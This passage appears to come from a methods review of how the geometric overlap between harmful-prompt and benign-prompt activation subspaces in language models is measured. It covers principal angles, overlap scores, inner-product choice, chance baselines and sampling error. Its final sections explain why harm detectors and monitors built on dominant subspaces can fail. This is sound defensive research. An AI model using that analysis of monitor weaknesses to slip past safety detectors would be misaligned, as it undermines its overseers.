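
Centring (subtracting $\mu$ from every activation first) removes the last term. Without it, the subspaces can end up capturing only the mean. Suppose harmful and benign activations share a mean of length 10 and vary at right angles to it with a total variance of 25. The mean then accounts for 100 of the 125 units of energy. If each subspace keeps just enough directions to capture 80% of the energy, each will contain only the mean direction. The two subspaces will then coincide even if the harmful and benign activations vary along completely different directions.

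The overlap score also depends on which mean the researcher subtracts. Subtracting each set's own mean removes the difference between the harmful and benign averages, $\delta = \mu_H - \mu_B$, and leaves only variation within each set, such as differences in topic and length. Subtracting the pooled mean of two equally large sets puts the harmful average at $\delta/2$ and the benign average at $-\delta/2$. Both subspaces may then contain $\delta$, so the harmfulness direction itself creates overlap. Subtracting the benign mean from both sets keeps $\delta$ in the harmful set only. This is the natural choice for testing whether harmful prompts differ from benign ones along directions in which benign prompts already vary. A difference-in-means direction needs no centring, because subtracting the same vector from every activation doesn't change the difference.

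Uncentred activations are appropriate when a defence acts on the whole activation, as AlphaSteer's matrix does. A matrix that mapped only centred benign activations to nearly zero could still add the same unwanted vector to every benign prompt's activation.

### Principal angles

The first principal angle between a harmful subspace $H$ and a benign subspace $B$ is the smallest angle between any direction in $H$ and any direction in $B$. Each later angle is the smallest between a direction in $H$ and a direction in $B$ that are perpendicular to the directions already used from their own subspace. The number of principal angles equals the dimension of the smaller subspace. Ye and Lim (2014) give the full definition in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*.

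Computing the angles takes no search. Any unit vector in $H$ has the form $Q_H a$ and any unit vector in $B$ has the form $Q_B b$, where $a$ and $b$ are also unit vectors. The cosine between them is

$$(Q_H a)^\top (Q_B b) = a^\top \big(Q_H^\top Q_B\big)\, b$$

The largest value this can take is the largest singular value of $Q_H^\top Q_B$. Repeating the argument on the directions orthogonal to those already found gives the other singular values, so the singular values are the cosines of the principal angles. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) derives this result for subspaces of unequal dimension. The standard numerical treatment is Björck and Golub's *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (1973).

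An example in four dimensions is small enough to work by hand. Let $H$ be the plane spanned by $e_1 = (1,0,0,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1,0,0)$, and let $B$ be the plane spanned by $b_1 = (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 0.28, 0, 0.96)$. Each pair consists of perpendicular unit vectors, so

$$Q_H^\top Q_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.28 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 0.8 and 0.28, and the principal angles are 36.9° and 73.7°.

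The bases must be orthonormal. The vectors $e_1$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$ span the same plane $H$ and both have length one, but they are not perpendicular. Using them directly gives singular values of 0.94 and 0.19, and so incorrect angles of about 20° and 79°. This mistake is easy to make because directions from several probes or several differences in means are rarely perpendicular. A recipe for Intel's mathematics library (Intel, 2025) starts with a pivoted QR factorisation, which produces perpendicular vectors and, with a threshold, shows how many of the original vectors are effectively linearly independent.

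Nearly parallel vectors also make the angles unstable. Björck and Golub found that how sensitive the angles are to input errors depends on the larger of the two matrices' condition numbers, and a matrix of such vectors has a very large condition number. The 55 harm probes of Shah and colleagues would be a poor basis for a 55-dimensional subspace, because most of them appear to be close to one dominant direction.

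Very small angles are sensitive to numerical precision because the cosine hardly changes near zero degrees. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so the smallest nonzero angle that a cosine can give is about 5 degrees. Single precision lowers that limit to about 0.02 degrees.

### Reducing the angles to one score

*Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) points out that no single angle fully describes how two subspaces lie relative to each other in a high-dimensional space. The smallest angle is an especially poor summary. In the example it is 36.9°, which suggests that $H$ lies fairly close to $B$, although $e_2$ is nearly perpendicular to $B$. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have a smallest angle of zero, as two identical subspaces do, and the shared direction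 might represent only prompt length. The largest angle can hide overlap, since it would be 90° even if the two subspaces shared nine directions and were perpendicular in the tenth.

Mode subspace overlap uses all the angles. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, define it for subspaces of dimension $k_H$ and $k_B$ as

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_H^\top Q_B\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_H, k_B)} = \frac{1}{\min(k_H,k_B)}\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

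where the subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Their definition has no centring step, so anyone who applies it as written to raw activations counts the means as part of the overlap.

In the example, MSO is $(0.64 + 0.0784)/2 = 0.359$, which is the average share of squared length that directions in $H$ have inside $B$. This average is a poor guide to any particular direction, because $B$ contains 64% of the squared length of $e_1$ but only 8% of that of $e_2$. If $e_1$ were the direction that caused refusal, anyone relying on the MSO would considerably underestimate how much a defence built on $e_1$ overlaps with benign activity.

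The Grassmann distance adds up the squared angles themselves, in radians. For two subspaces of the same dimension $k$,

$$d = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad d_{\max} = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{k}$$

The example gives a distance of $\sqrt{0.644^2 + 1.287^2} = 1.439$ radians, or 0.648 of the maximum. Since the maximum grows with $k$, raw distances at different ranks are not comparable.

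MSO and Grassmann distance emphasise different pairs of directions. The closer pair contributes 89% of the sum in MSO, while the more distant pair contributes 80% of the squared Grassmann distance. Pairs of planes with the same MSO can therefore be at different distances:

| Principal angles | MSO | Grassmann distance | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.1°, 90° | 0.359 | 1.667 | 0.751 |
| 36.9°, 73.7° | 0.359 | 1.439 | 0.648 |
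| 53.2°, 53.2° | 0.359 | 1.313 | 0.591 |

A defence such as a detector or steering method might be able to use a direction in $H$ that is orthogonal to the benign subspace $B$. There is such a direction in the first row but not in the last, where every direction in $H$ has 36% of its squared length inside $B$.

Other scores are functions of the same angles. Ye and Lim note that any distance that stays the same when the whole space rotates must be such a function. The chordal distance, $\big(\sum_i \sin^2\theta_i\big)^{1/2}$, equals $\sqrt{k(1-\mathrm{MSO})}$ for subspaces of equal dimension, so it adds no information beyond MSO and $k$. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) uses the mean cosine, which would be 0.54 in the example. An overlap of 0.54 in one paper and 0.36 in another may therefore describe the same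 geometry. Readers can convert between scores if a paper lists the angles.

### Rank and unequal dimensions

The same example shows how strongly the scores depend on the number of benign directions. Suppose that $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the first two principal components of the benign activations, and that the next two are $(-0.6, 0, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0, -0.96, 0, 0.28)$. The harmful plane $H$ stays fixed while the rank of $B$ grows:

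| Rank of $B$ | Principal angles | MSO | Average share of $H$ inside $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9° | 0.640 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 36.9°, 73.7° | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| 3 | 0°, 73.7° | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0°, 0° | 1 | 1 |

At rank 3, the two subspaces must share a direction, because their dimensions add up to more than four. At rank 4, $B$ is the whole space, so it contains every harmful direction.

MSO falls before it rises because it divides by the smaller dimension. At rank 1, $B$ is the smaller subspace, so MSO measures how much of $B$ lies inside $H$. Once $B$ is larger than $H$, MSO measures how much of $H$ lies inside $B$. Dividing by $k_H$ throughout, as in the last column, always measures how much of $H$ lies inside $B$, so the result can never fall as $B$ grows. This is the better measure when the harmful subspace is fixed. Dividing by $k_B$ would show how much of the benign subspace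 is exposed to a defence that acts on all of $H$.

Ye and Lim extend the Grassmann distance to subspaces of unequal dimension by measuring from the smaller subspace to the nearest subspace of the same dimension inside the larger one. The distance combines the principal angles between the two subspaces, one for each dimension of the smaller. It is zero whenever one subspace contains the other, so it is not a true metric. Ye and Lim also give a version that is a metric, which uses the furthest subspace instead. The first version is better suited to measuring overlap, because a harmful direction inside $B$ should count as fully overlapping however large $B$ is.

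Researchers often choose the rank through an energy threshold, the same rule that defines effective rank. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses 90% to define a safety subspace, although that subspace is made of fine-tuning weights, not activations. Suppose the four benign components in the example have variances of 60, 25, 10 and 5. An 80% threshold keeps two of them and a 90% threshold keeps three, which raises MSO from 0.359 to 0.539. The same threshold can also give the harmful and benign sets very different ranks if one set's variance is more concentrated. An absolute cut-off on variance is even less suitable, because residual-stream activations grow from layer to layer, and later layers would keep more components for that reason alone.

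Lombardo and colleagues treat rank as the resolution of the measurement. They compared subspaces across the layers of eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, at ranks from 1% to 50% of the activation's dimension. Higher ranks retained more energy but made all layers look alike, while lower ranks gave noisier results. Ranks of 5% to 15% were a good compromise in their setting, but that range may not transfer to subspaces built from harmful and benign prompts, because theirs came from maps trained to predict the next token. Testing a range of ranks is still a useful check. The three phases they describe, in which similarity between neighbouring layers rises, levels off and then falls, appeared at every rank they tested, so the finding does not depend on which of those ranks they chose.

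An overlap study should report how overlap changes with rank. The simplest version holds $H$ fixed, increases the rank of $B$ from 1, and plots the share of $H$ inside $B$ alongside the benign energy retained. If $H$ has several dimensions, its rank should vary too. Ponkshe and colleagues plot MSO over a range of energy thresholds, together with the overlap expected from random subspaces, which also rises with rank. A curve distinguishes a harmful direction that lies mostly within the first few benign components from one that $B$ captures only near full rank. A single score at a 99% energy threshold might be close to 1 for both.

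### The choice of inner product

All these angles depend on an inner product, the rule that multiplies two vectors to give a number. The ordinary rule adds up the products of their coordinates. A more general rule uses a symmetric, positive definite weight matrix $M$:

$$\langle x, y\rangle_M = x^\top M y, \qquad \cos_M(x,y) = \frac{x^\top M y}{\sqrt{x^\top M x}\,\sqrt{y^\top M y}}$$

Suppose that $M$ gives the third coordinate a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1. The inner product of $e_1$ and $b_1$ is still 0.8, but the length of $b_1$ grows from 1 to $\sqrt{0.64 + 4 \times 0.36} = 1.442$. The cosine drops to 0.555 and the angle increases from 36.9° to 56.3°. The second pair is zero in the third coordinate and stays at 73.7°, so MSO falls from 0.359 to 0.193, although the planes $H$ and $B$ have not changed. To compute such angles, one can factor $M$ as $L^\top L$, multiply every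 vector by $L$ and proceed as usual. *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product* (Knyazev and Argentati, 2002) studies the numerical computation of these weighted angles.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) sort common measurements by the structure they require. Principal angles and Grassmann distance depend on the inner product, but whether one subspace contains another and how many dimensions they share do not. Perpendicularity is therefore a weaker finding than it sounds, because when two planes share no direction, as in the example, some choice of $M$ makes them exactly perpendicular. The inner product also affects which benign directions are compared. Computing a difference in means doesn't require an inner product, but principal component analysis uses one to rank directions by variance, so rescaling a coordinate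 can change which component comes first.

The ordinary product is a practical choice because plain probes take dot products with activations. It also has some support in how the models work. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models divide activations by their root-mean-square size, which is proportional to ordinary length, before the attention and MLP steps use them. This argument holds for the residual stream but not inside an attention head, which compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors. In standard dot-product attention, doubling one coordinate of every query and halving the same coordinate of every key changes the angles between keys but not the model's output, so those angles are not a property of the function the model computes. Yao and colleagues show that a restricted version of this freedom remains with rotary position encoding, which many current models use.

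Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, raise a similar problem at the model's output. The model scores each possible next word $y$ by multiplying its final activation $\lambda(x)$ by a stored vector $\gamma(y)$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

Replacing every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the angles. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product.

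Their alternative is the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. For example, a word's language can vary independently of whether it refers to a man or a woman, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". If independent concepts are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary, the weight matrix $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ is one solution for word vectors, although Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing it over the others. With this choice, most pairs among 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts such as different verb forms.

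Harmful and benign directions are directions for activations, not for word vectors, so they need the inverse weight, $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$. This version has a simple meaning:

$$u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\, v = \mathrm{Cov}\big(u\cdot\gamma,\; v\cdot\gamma\big)$$

Adding $u$ to the final activation changes each word's score by $u \cdot \gamma$. The causal cosine between $u$ and $v$ is therefore the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the two directions' changes to word scores. This is a good measure of whether two directions have similar immediate effects on the output. But researchers usually extract harmfulness directions from intermediate layers, where later layers still transform the activation, and Park and colleagues do not address those layers. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also objects that the perpendicularity reported in this line of work appears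 almost everywhere, including where it should not.

Covariance whitening uses $M = \Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. It stops a few high-variance coordinates from dominating every cosine. It also corresponds to Fisher's discriminant, which has weights $\Sigma^{-1}u$ for a difference in means $u$. The product $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$ is therefore the change in the discriminant's output when the activations shift by $v$.

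The drawback of whitening is that it automatically shrinks overlap with high-variance directions. Suppose a harmful direction has half its squared length along a benign component of variance 100 and half along a direction of variance 1. Its angle to the benign component is 45° before whitening. After whitening, the benign part holds only 1% of the squared length and the angle is 84°. The whitened angle is the relevant one for a Fisher detector, which discounts the noisy component. It is misleading for steering, because adding the vector still moves the activation just as far along the benign component. Researchers must also choose the benign components before whitening, because afterwards all directions have equal variance and can't be ranked by it.

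| Inner product | Weight matrix for activations | When two directions are perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Identity | A difference-in-means detector for one does not respond to shifts along the other |
| Whitened | $\Sigma^{-1}$ | A Fisher detector for one does not respond to shifts along the other |
| Causal | $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ | Their effects on word scores are uncorrelated across the vocabulary |

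The ordinary inner product is a sensible default for the residual stream, with a second inner product added where the defence requires it. Comparing a probe with a steering vector needs extra care because the two change differently when the coordinates are rescaled. Suppose a probe and a steering vector both have entries (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), so the angle between them is zero. If the third coordinate of every activation doubles, the steering vector must become (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0) to have the same effect, but the probe must become (0.8, 0, 0.3, 0) to give the same scores. The angle between them is now about 36°. For a Fisher detector, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ avoids the problem, because it recovers the difference in means, which changes with the coordinates in the same way as a steering vector.

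One reply to these worries is that a developer has one trained model, and the angles measured in that model's own coordinates are facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this but add that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must first show that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs.

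## Judging an overlap against chance, sampling error and shared variance

The angle between a harmful and a benign direction can be stable across random seeds and still be no smaller than the angle between two unrelated directions. It can also change a lot with a new sample of prompts. An overlap score means little until researchers have checked for both problems, and most of the checks are short calculations.

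### Chance baselines

The simplest baseline replaces one of the two directions with a random unit vector that is equally likely to point in any direction in the $d$-dimensional activation space. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the random vector's cosine with any fixed direction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have activations of 4,096 numbers, which makes the standard deviation 1/64, or about 0.016. About 95% of random vectors lie between 88 and 92 degrees from the fixed direction.

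Cosines between random directions vary more in smaller models. The 12 models in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* have activations with 896 to 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation of these cosines is between 0.022 and 0.033. The average angle between the harm direction and the leading benign component is 82 degrees, a cosine of about 0.14. This is four to seven standard deviations from zero, so by this baseline the overlap is small but not due to chance.

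Mode subspace overlap (MSO) has a similar baseline. For random subspaces, $Q_H^\top Q_B$ has $k_H k_B$ entries, each of them a cosine whose square averages $1/d$. Adding these up and dividing by the smaller dimension gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MSO}] = \frac{k_H k_B}{d\,\min(k_H,k_B)} = \frac{\max(k_H,k_B)}{d}$$

With $k_H = 10$, $k_B = 100$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the expected value is 0.024 and the standard deviation is about 0.001. An MSO of 0.03 would be five standard deviations above chance, but directions in the harmful subspace would on average have only 3% of their squared length inside the benign one. A score can therefore be several standard deviations above this baseline and still be too small to matter. If the benign subspace had 2,000 dimensions, the baseline would be 0.49, and a score of 0.5 would indicate almost no overlap beyond chance.

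### Uneven variance

Vectors that could point anywhere are a poor model of directions computed from real prompts. Activations vary much more along some axes than along others, and so do differences between average activations. Two unrelated differences will both lean towards the high-variance axes and therefore towards the same line. For two vectors drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$,

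$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2} = \frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ when every axis has the same variance, and it falls towards 1 as a single axis comes to dominate. (It is not the same as effective rank.)

Suppose ten of 4,096 axes each have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 0.25. The ten axes hold about half of the total variance, and the effective dimension is only about 41. The standard deviation of a chance cosine rises from 0.016 under the random-vector baseline to 0.16. An angle of 75 degrees would be 17 standard deviations from perpendicular under that baseline but fewer than two after accounting for the uneven variance.

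The angle to a principal component expected by chance can be estimated from that component's share of the variance. On average, a vector drawn from the distribution has roughly that share of its squared length along the component. Llorente-Saguer's angle of 82 degrees to the leading component corresponds to a share of 2%. One hundred benign prompts have at most 99 components, so the leading one must hold at least 1% of their variance and normally holds much more. If it held 10%, an unrelated difference between two sets of prompts would typically have a cosine of about 0.32 with it, an angle of 72 degrees. The harm direction would then overlap with the leading benign component less than expected by chance, although the same overlap looks significant against the random-vector baseline.

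A covariance-matched baseline estimates the covariance $\Sigma$ from the activations and draws random vectors from a distribution with that covariance. Label shuffling gets a similar result without estimating $\Sigma$. The researcher pools the harmful and benign prompts, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, computes the difference in means and records its cosine with the benign direction. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often chance alone would match the real cosine. If each repetition also repeats the choice of layer, the baseline accounts for picking the best of 30 layers.

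When the harmful and benign means are far apart, shuffled directions lean towards their difference $\delta$. This happens because shuffling draws from the pooled prompts, which have covariance $\Sigma + \delta\delta^\top/4$ if the two sets are equally large and share the covariance $\Sigma$. Splitting only the benign prompts at random avoids this, but it still tests only whether the direction is noise. Testing whether harm is unusual among topics requires contrasts between harmless topics, such as cooking and history. If those directions overlap with the benign subspace as much as the harm direction does, the overlap is not specific to harm.

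Uneven variance matters even more for MSO, because principal components follow the high-variance axes. In the example with ten strong axes, two samples of 5,000 ordinary prompts would have nearly the same ten leading components, so their MSO would be close to 1, compared with a random baseline of 0.002. Almost any two sets of prompts given to the same model should score above the random baseline, so the score between two unrelated benign sets is a more useful reference.

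### Sampling error

A difference in means computed from a finite sample is the true difference $\delta$ plus noise. The squared length of the noise averages the total variance divided by the number of prompts, summed over the two classes. Two researchers who estimate the same direction from separate prompts share $\delta$ but not the noise, so the expected cosine between their estimates is approximately

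$$r = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n_H}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}$$

This is the reliability of the direction. Take a true difference of length 10, a total variance of 10,000 in each class and 100 prompts per class. The signal contributes 100 to the squared length and the noise contributes 200, so $r$ is 100/300, or 0.33. Two honest estimates of one and the same direction would lie about 70 degrees apart. The cosine between an estimate and the true direction is $\sqrt{r}$, which is how the last column of this table follows from the second:

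| Prompts per class | Cosine between two estimates | Angle between two estimates | Angle from estimate to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 87° | 77° |
| 50 | 0.20 | 78° | 63° |
| 100 | 0.33 | 71° | 55° |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 34° | 24° |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 11° | 8° |

An unstable direction can still be an excellent detector. Suppose the variance of 10,000 is spread evenly over 4,096 axes, so the standard deviation along any direction is about 1.56. A direction estimated from 100 prompts per class, 55 degrees from the true direction, still separates the class averages by 5.8, or 3.7 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.995. Two such detectors could be 70 degrees apart purely because of sampling noise, even though both are almost flawless.

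High detection scores therefore do not show that an angle has stopped changing as prompts are added. Llorente-Saguer found that the difference in means stopped improving as a detector at about 50 prompts per class, but the direction may have kept changing. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the evaluation prompts, so they measure uncertainty about detection with a fixed direction. This uncertainty can be large. In the Qwen2.5 base model, the difference in means detected 66% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, with a 95% interval from 50% to 76%. For its angles, the paper reports the spread across models. The 12 models are three versions each of four families, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent observations.

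A split-half check measures reliability directly. It divides the prompts of each class into random halves, computes a direction from each half, takes the cosine and averages over many splits. Each half has only half the data, so this average, $r_{1/2}$, understates the reliability of the full sample. A standard formula corrects for that:

$$r = \frac{2\,r_{1/2}}{1 + r_{1/2}}$$

In the example, halves of 50 prompts would give 0.20, from which the formula gives 0.33, matching the table. Principal components need the same check. When two components have nearly equal variance, they can swap order or mix from one half to the other, even though the plane they span barely changes. The MSO between the two halves' subspaces is then a better measure of stability than the cosine between individual components.

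Noise pulls the cosine between two independently estimated directions towards zero. Dividing by the reliabilities undoes this on average:

$$\cos_{\text{true}}(u,v) \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}(u,v)}{\sqrt{r_u\, r_v}}$$

If a harm direction has a reliability of 0.33 and a benign direction has one of 0.75, the correction raises an observed cosine of 0.20 to 0.40 and lowers the angle from 78 to 66 degrees. Without it, a study with few prompts will tend to make harm look nearly perpendicular to everything else. But the correction magnifies the remaining noise, can return a cosine above 1 when the reliabilities are low, and assumes that the errors in $u$ and $v$ are independent. The corrected cosine is best reported next to the raw value.

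Noise has the opposite effect on the overlap with a benign subspace. The noise in a difference in means varies most along the axes where the activations vary most, which are the axes that a benign subspace contains. Suppose the true harm direction is perpendicular to a subspace $B$ that holds 80% of the variance in both classes. With 100 prompts per class, the estimate has a squared length of 300, of which 160 is noise inside $B$. So 53% of the estimated direction's squared length lies inside $B$, although none of the true direction's does. With 1,000 prompts per class, the figure is still 13%.

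Splitting the data removes this bias too. With $\hat\delta_1$ and $\hat\delta_2$ computed from separate halves, and $B$ from a third set of prompts, the estimate

$$\hat{s} = \frac{(Q_B^\top\hat\delta_1)\cdot(Q_B^\top\hat\delta_2)}{\hat\delta_1\cdot\hat\delta_2}$$

multiplies only independent noise terms, which cancel on average in both the numerator and the denominator. Any single split can give a negative value or one above 1, so the numerator and the denominator should each be averaged over many splits before dividing.

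Bootstrap intervals show how much an angle might vary. Each round draws prompts with replacement within each class and recomputes the direction and the angle. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting angles. Each round should draw or omit rewordings of the same request together, since treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. The intervals also need a correction, because each round adds noise to an already noisy estimate. In the running example, this noise increases the direction's squared length from 300 to about 500, so an observed cosine of 0.30 with a fixed axis would average about 0.23 across the rounds. Without a correction, the interval would be too close to 90 degrees.

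### Reused benign prompts

Many studies compute several harmful directions against one benign sample, which makes the errors in those directions dependent. Let $A$ and $C$ be two sets of $n$ prompts, and let $B$ be a set of $n_B$ prompts, all drawn from the same distribution. The true differences are zero, so the directions $\hat\mu_A - \hat\mu_B$ and $\hat\mu_C - \hat\mu_B$ are pure noise. But both contain the error in $\hat\mu_B$, and their expected cosine is approximately

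$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n_B}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)} = \frac{n}{n+n_B}$$

With equal sample sizes, the expected cosine is 0.5, so two meaningless directions would lie about 60 degrees apart in a space where random vectors are almost perpendicular. Collecting more prompts for every set does not help, because the ratio stays the same. Making the benign sample ten times larger than the others lowers the cosine to 0.09, and using a separate benign sample for each direction lowers it to zero. The artefact changes sign when the shared sample is subtracted in one direction and added in the other, so $\hat\mu_A - \hat\mu_B$ and $\hat\mu_B - \hat\mu_C$ have an expected cosine of −0.5.

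Shah and colleagues trained 55 probes, each apparently contrasting ten harmful prompts with the same ten prompts from Alpaca. If the probes had been differences in means and contained only noise, every pair would have had a cosine of about 0.5, and one dominant direction would have accounted for $(1 + 54 \times 0.5)/55$, or 51%, of their total squared length. Noise alone would therefore have created substantial apparent structure, but well short of the 95% behind their finding of rank 1. Trained probes need not follow the formula exactly, but shared noise alone probably does not explain the result.

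### Overlap between maths and harmful prompts

Ponkshe and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) made the most direct measurement of overlap between harmful and benign subspaces. They studied five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5 in three sizes, Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-2 7B. The benign prompts were competition problems from the MATH dataset. One harmful set came from BeaverTails, which contains questions and answers labelled for harm, and the other from ToxiGen, which contains machine-generated statements, including implicit hate speech. Each dataset supplied 5,000 prompts.

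Ponkshe and colleagues ran these prompts through the aligned model and two fine-tuned versions of it, one trained on useful data and the other on a mixture of useful and harmful data. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the last generated token and stacked the results into one matrix per dataset. They then computed the MSO between the matrices' dominant subspaces at a range of energy thresholds and averaged it over the layers between 65% and 90% of the model's depth.

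The subspaces for maths and harmful prompts overlapped more than random subspaces in every comparison. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths, and sometimes the overlap with maths was larger. In some models the subspaces were close even at low thresholds, while in others the overlap became substantial only as the thresholds rose. Further tests on one or two Qwen models showed the same pattern at individual layers, with tokens from early in the response, and with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset in place of maths.

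An overlap above the random baseline is weak evidence, because uneven variance would produce one for nearly any pair of datasets. The comparison between the two harmful sets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, is much more informative. If harm dominated the variation in activations, these sets should resemble each other more than either resembles algebra. They did not consistently do so, which is good evidence that the leading components mostly represent something other than harm. Genre is a likely candidate, since questions to an assistant and toxic statements about groups of people differ in form and subject. Comparing two harmful sets matched in form, or two unrelated benign sets, would test this more cleanly.

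Ponkshe and colleagues describe no centring step for the activations, so a mean common to all the datasets may have raised every score. That could explain why the subspaces of some models were already close at low thresholds. A common mean would also shrink the differences between pairs by moving all the scores towards 1. Repeating the measurement after subtracting each dataset's own mean would show how much of the overlap is shared variation.

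Using the last generated token also adds some uncertainty. By then the model has finished a solution, a refusal or some other reply, so the activation reflects the response as well as the prompt. Responses that end with the same punctuation or closing marker might have similar activations for that reason. The tests with early tokens make this less likely to explain the whole result, but they covered only two of the five models.

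Most of the paper concerns weights instead of activations. Ponkshe and colleagues found the dominant directions of the weight change that turns a base model into an aligned one. Removing those directions from later fine-tuning updates reduced harmfulness and maths performance at similar rates. The dominant subspaces of useful and harmful fine-tuning updates also overlapped more with each other than either did with those of the alignment update. They concluded that these directions serve learning in general.

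Their results hint at some selectivity. In Llama-2 7B, full fine-tuning on useful data raised maths accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30, and full fine-tuning on harmful data raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. When they kept only the part of each update along the top half of the alignment directions, accuracy reached 0.26 and harmfulness reached 2.61. Random directions gave 0.25 and about 2.1. The alignment directions' advantage over random ones was therefore larger for harmfulness than for maths, which would not be expected if they formed a purely general learning subspace. However, the two scores have different scales, and one model at one setting is weak evidence.

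### Shared variance and separability

Ponkshe and colleagues infer from the activation results that language models do not separate safe and unsafe modes of activation internally. This is hard to reconcile with linear detectors that rank almost every harmful prompt above almost every benign one, unless shared variance and separability are treated as different properties.

Suppose that harmful and benign activations vary along the same ten axes, with a variance of 100 on each, and have the same averages there. Along an eleventh axis the variance is only 0.01, but the two averages are 1 apart, which is ten standard deviations. A 99% energy threshold keeps the same ten axes for both classes and drops the eleventh, so the MSO is exactly 1. Subtracting the pooled mean instead of each class's own would keep the difference between the averages, but this adds only 0.25 to a total of about 1,000,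 so the threshold would still drop the eleventh axis. Yet if the activations are normally distributed, a detector that uses the eleventh axis would misrank only about one in a trillion pairs of a harmful and a benign activation.

MSO compares the axes along which each class varies most, while a linear detector needs an axis along which the difference between the classes is large relative to the variation within them. High overlap between the dominant subspaces is therefore compatible with any degree of separation between the classes, from none to perfect.

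Llorente-Saguer found a milder version of this in real models. The leading benign and harmful components were 65 degrees apart on average, and only 39 degrees apart in one model, so the two kinds of prompt shared some of their strongest variation. As a detector, the leading benign component had an average AUROC of 0.665, hardly better than a random direction's 0.64 or so. It never caught more than 4% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Difference-in-means directions from the same prompts detected harm almost perfectly.

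Real models must be less extreme than the ten-axis example, because a difference in means works well on actual prompts but would fail in the example. With 100 prompts per class, noise from the ten high-variance axes would outweigh the small gap on the eleventh, giving an AUROC of about 0.51. Only a method that accounts for variance, such as Fisher's discriminant, would find the right axis. The gap between harmful and benign activations in real models therefore cannot be confined to such a low-variance axis.

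*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) provides further evidence of separation. It reports that representations of high-level meaning lie in low-dimensional subspaces and are linearly separable. The separation is clearer in deeper layers and under prompts that elicit alignment behaviour, even when the surface content stays the same, which makes vocabulary a less likely explanation.

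Linear separability is only meaningful on prompts that were not used to fit the detector. In a space of 896 or more dimensions, some hyperplane can almost always divide two hundred prompts perfectly, however they are labelled. Llorente-Saguer's detection figures avoid this problem because they come from held-out prompts, but prompt style may still account for some of the separation.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Ponkshe and colleagues make a narrower claim that avoids most of the conflict. In an appendix, they accept that individual directions can strongly affect refusal in a given model. But they deny that there is a stable, low-dimensional subspace that uniquely encodes safety and that a developer could edit without affecting useful abilities. A linear detector does not refute this, since a direction can separate harmful from benign prompts without being unique, stable under fine-tuning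 or free of other functions.

### Filtering by dominant subspaces

The overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues measured is a serious problem for any defence that defines harm by the dominant components of harmful activations. If a defence removed the ten strong axes in the example because they hold nearly all the variance of harmful prompts, it would also remove nearly all the variance of benign prompts. This would probably impair the model's ordinary abilities, and it would leave the harmful–benign gap on the eleventh axis intact. A monitor that flagged prompts with high energy in those ten axes would do no better than guessing.

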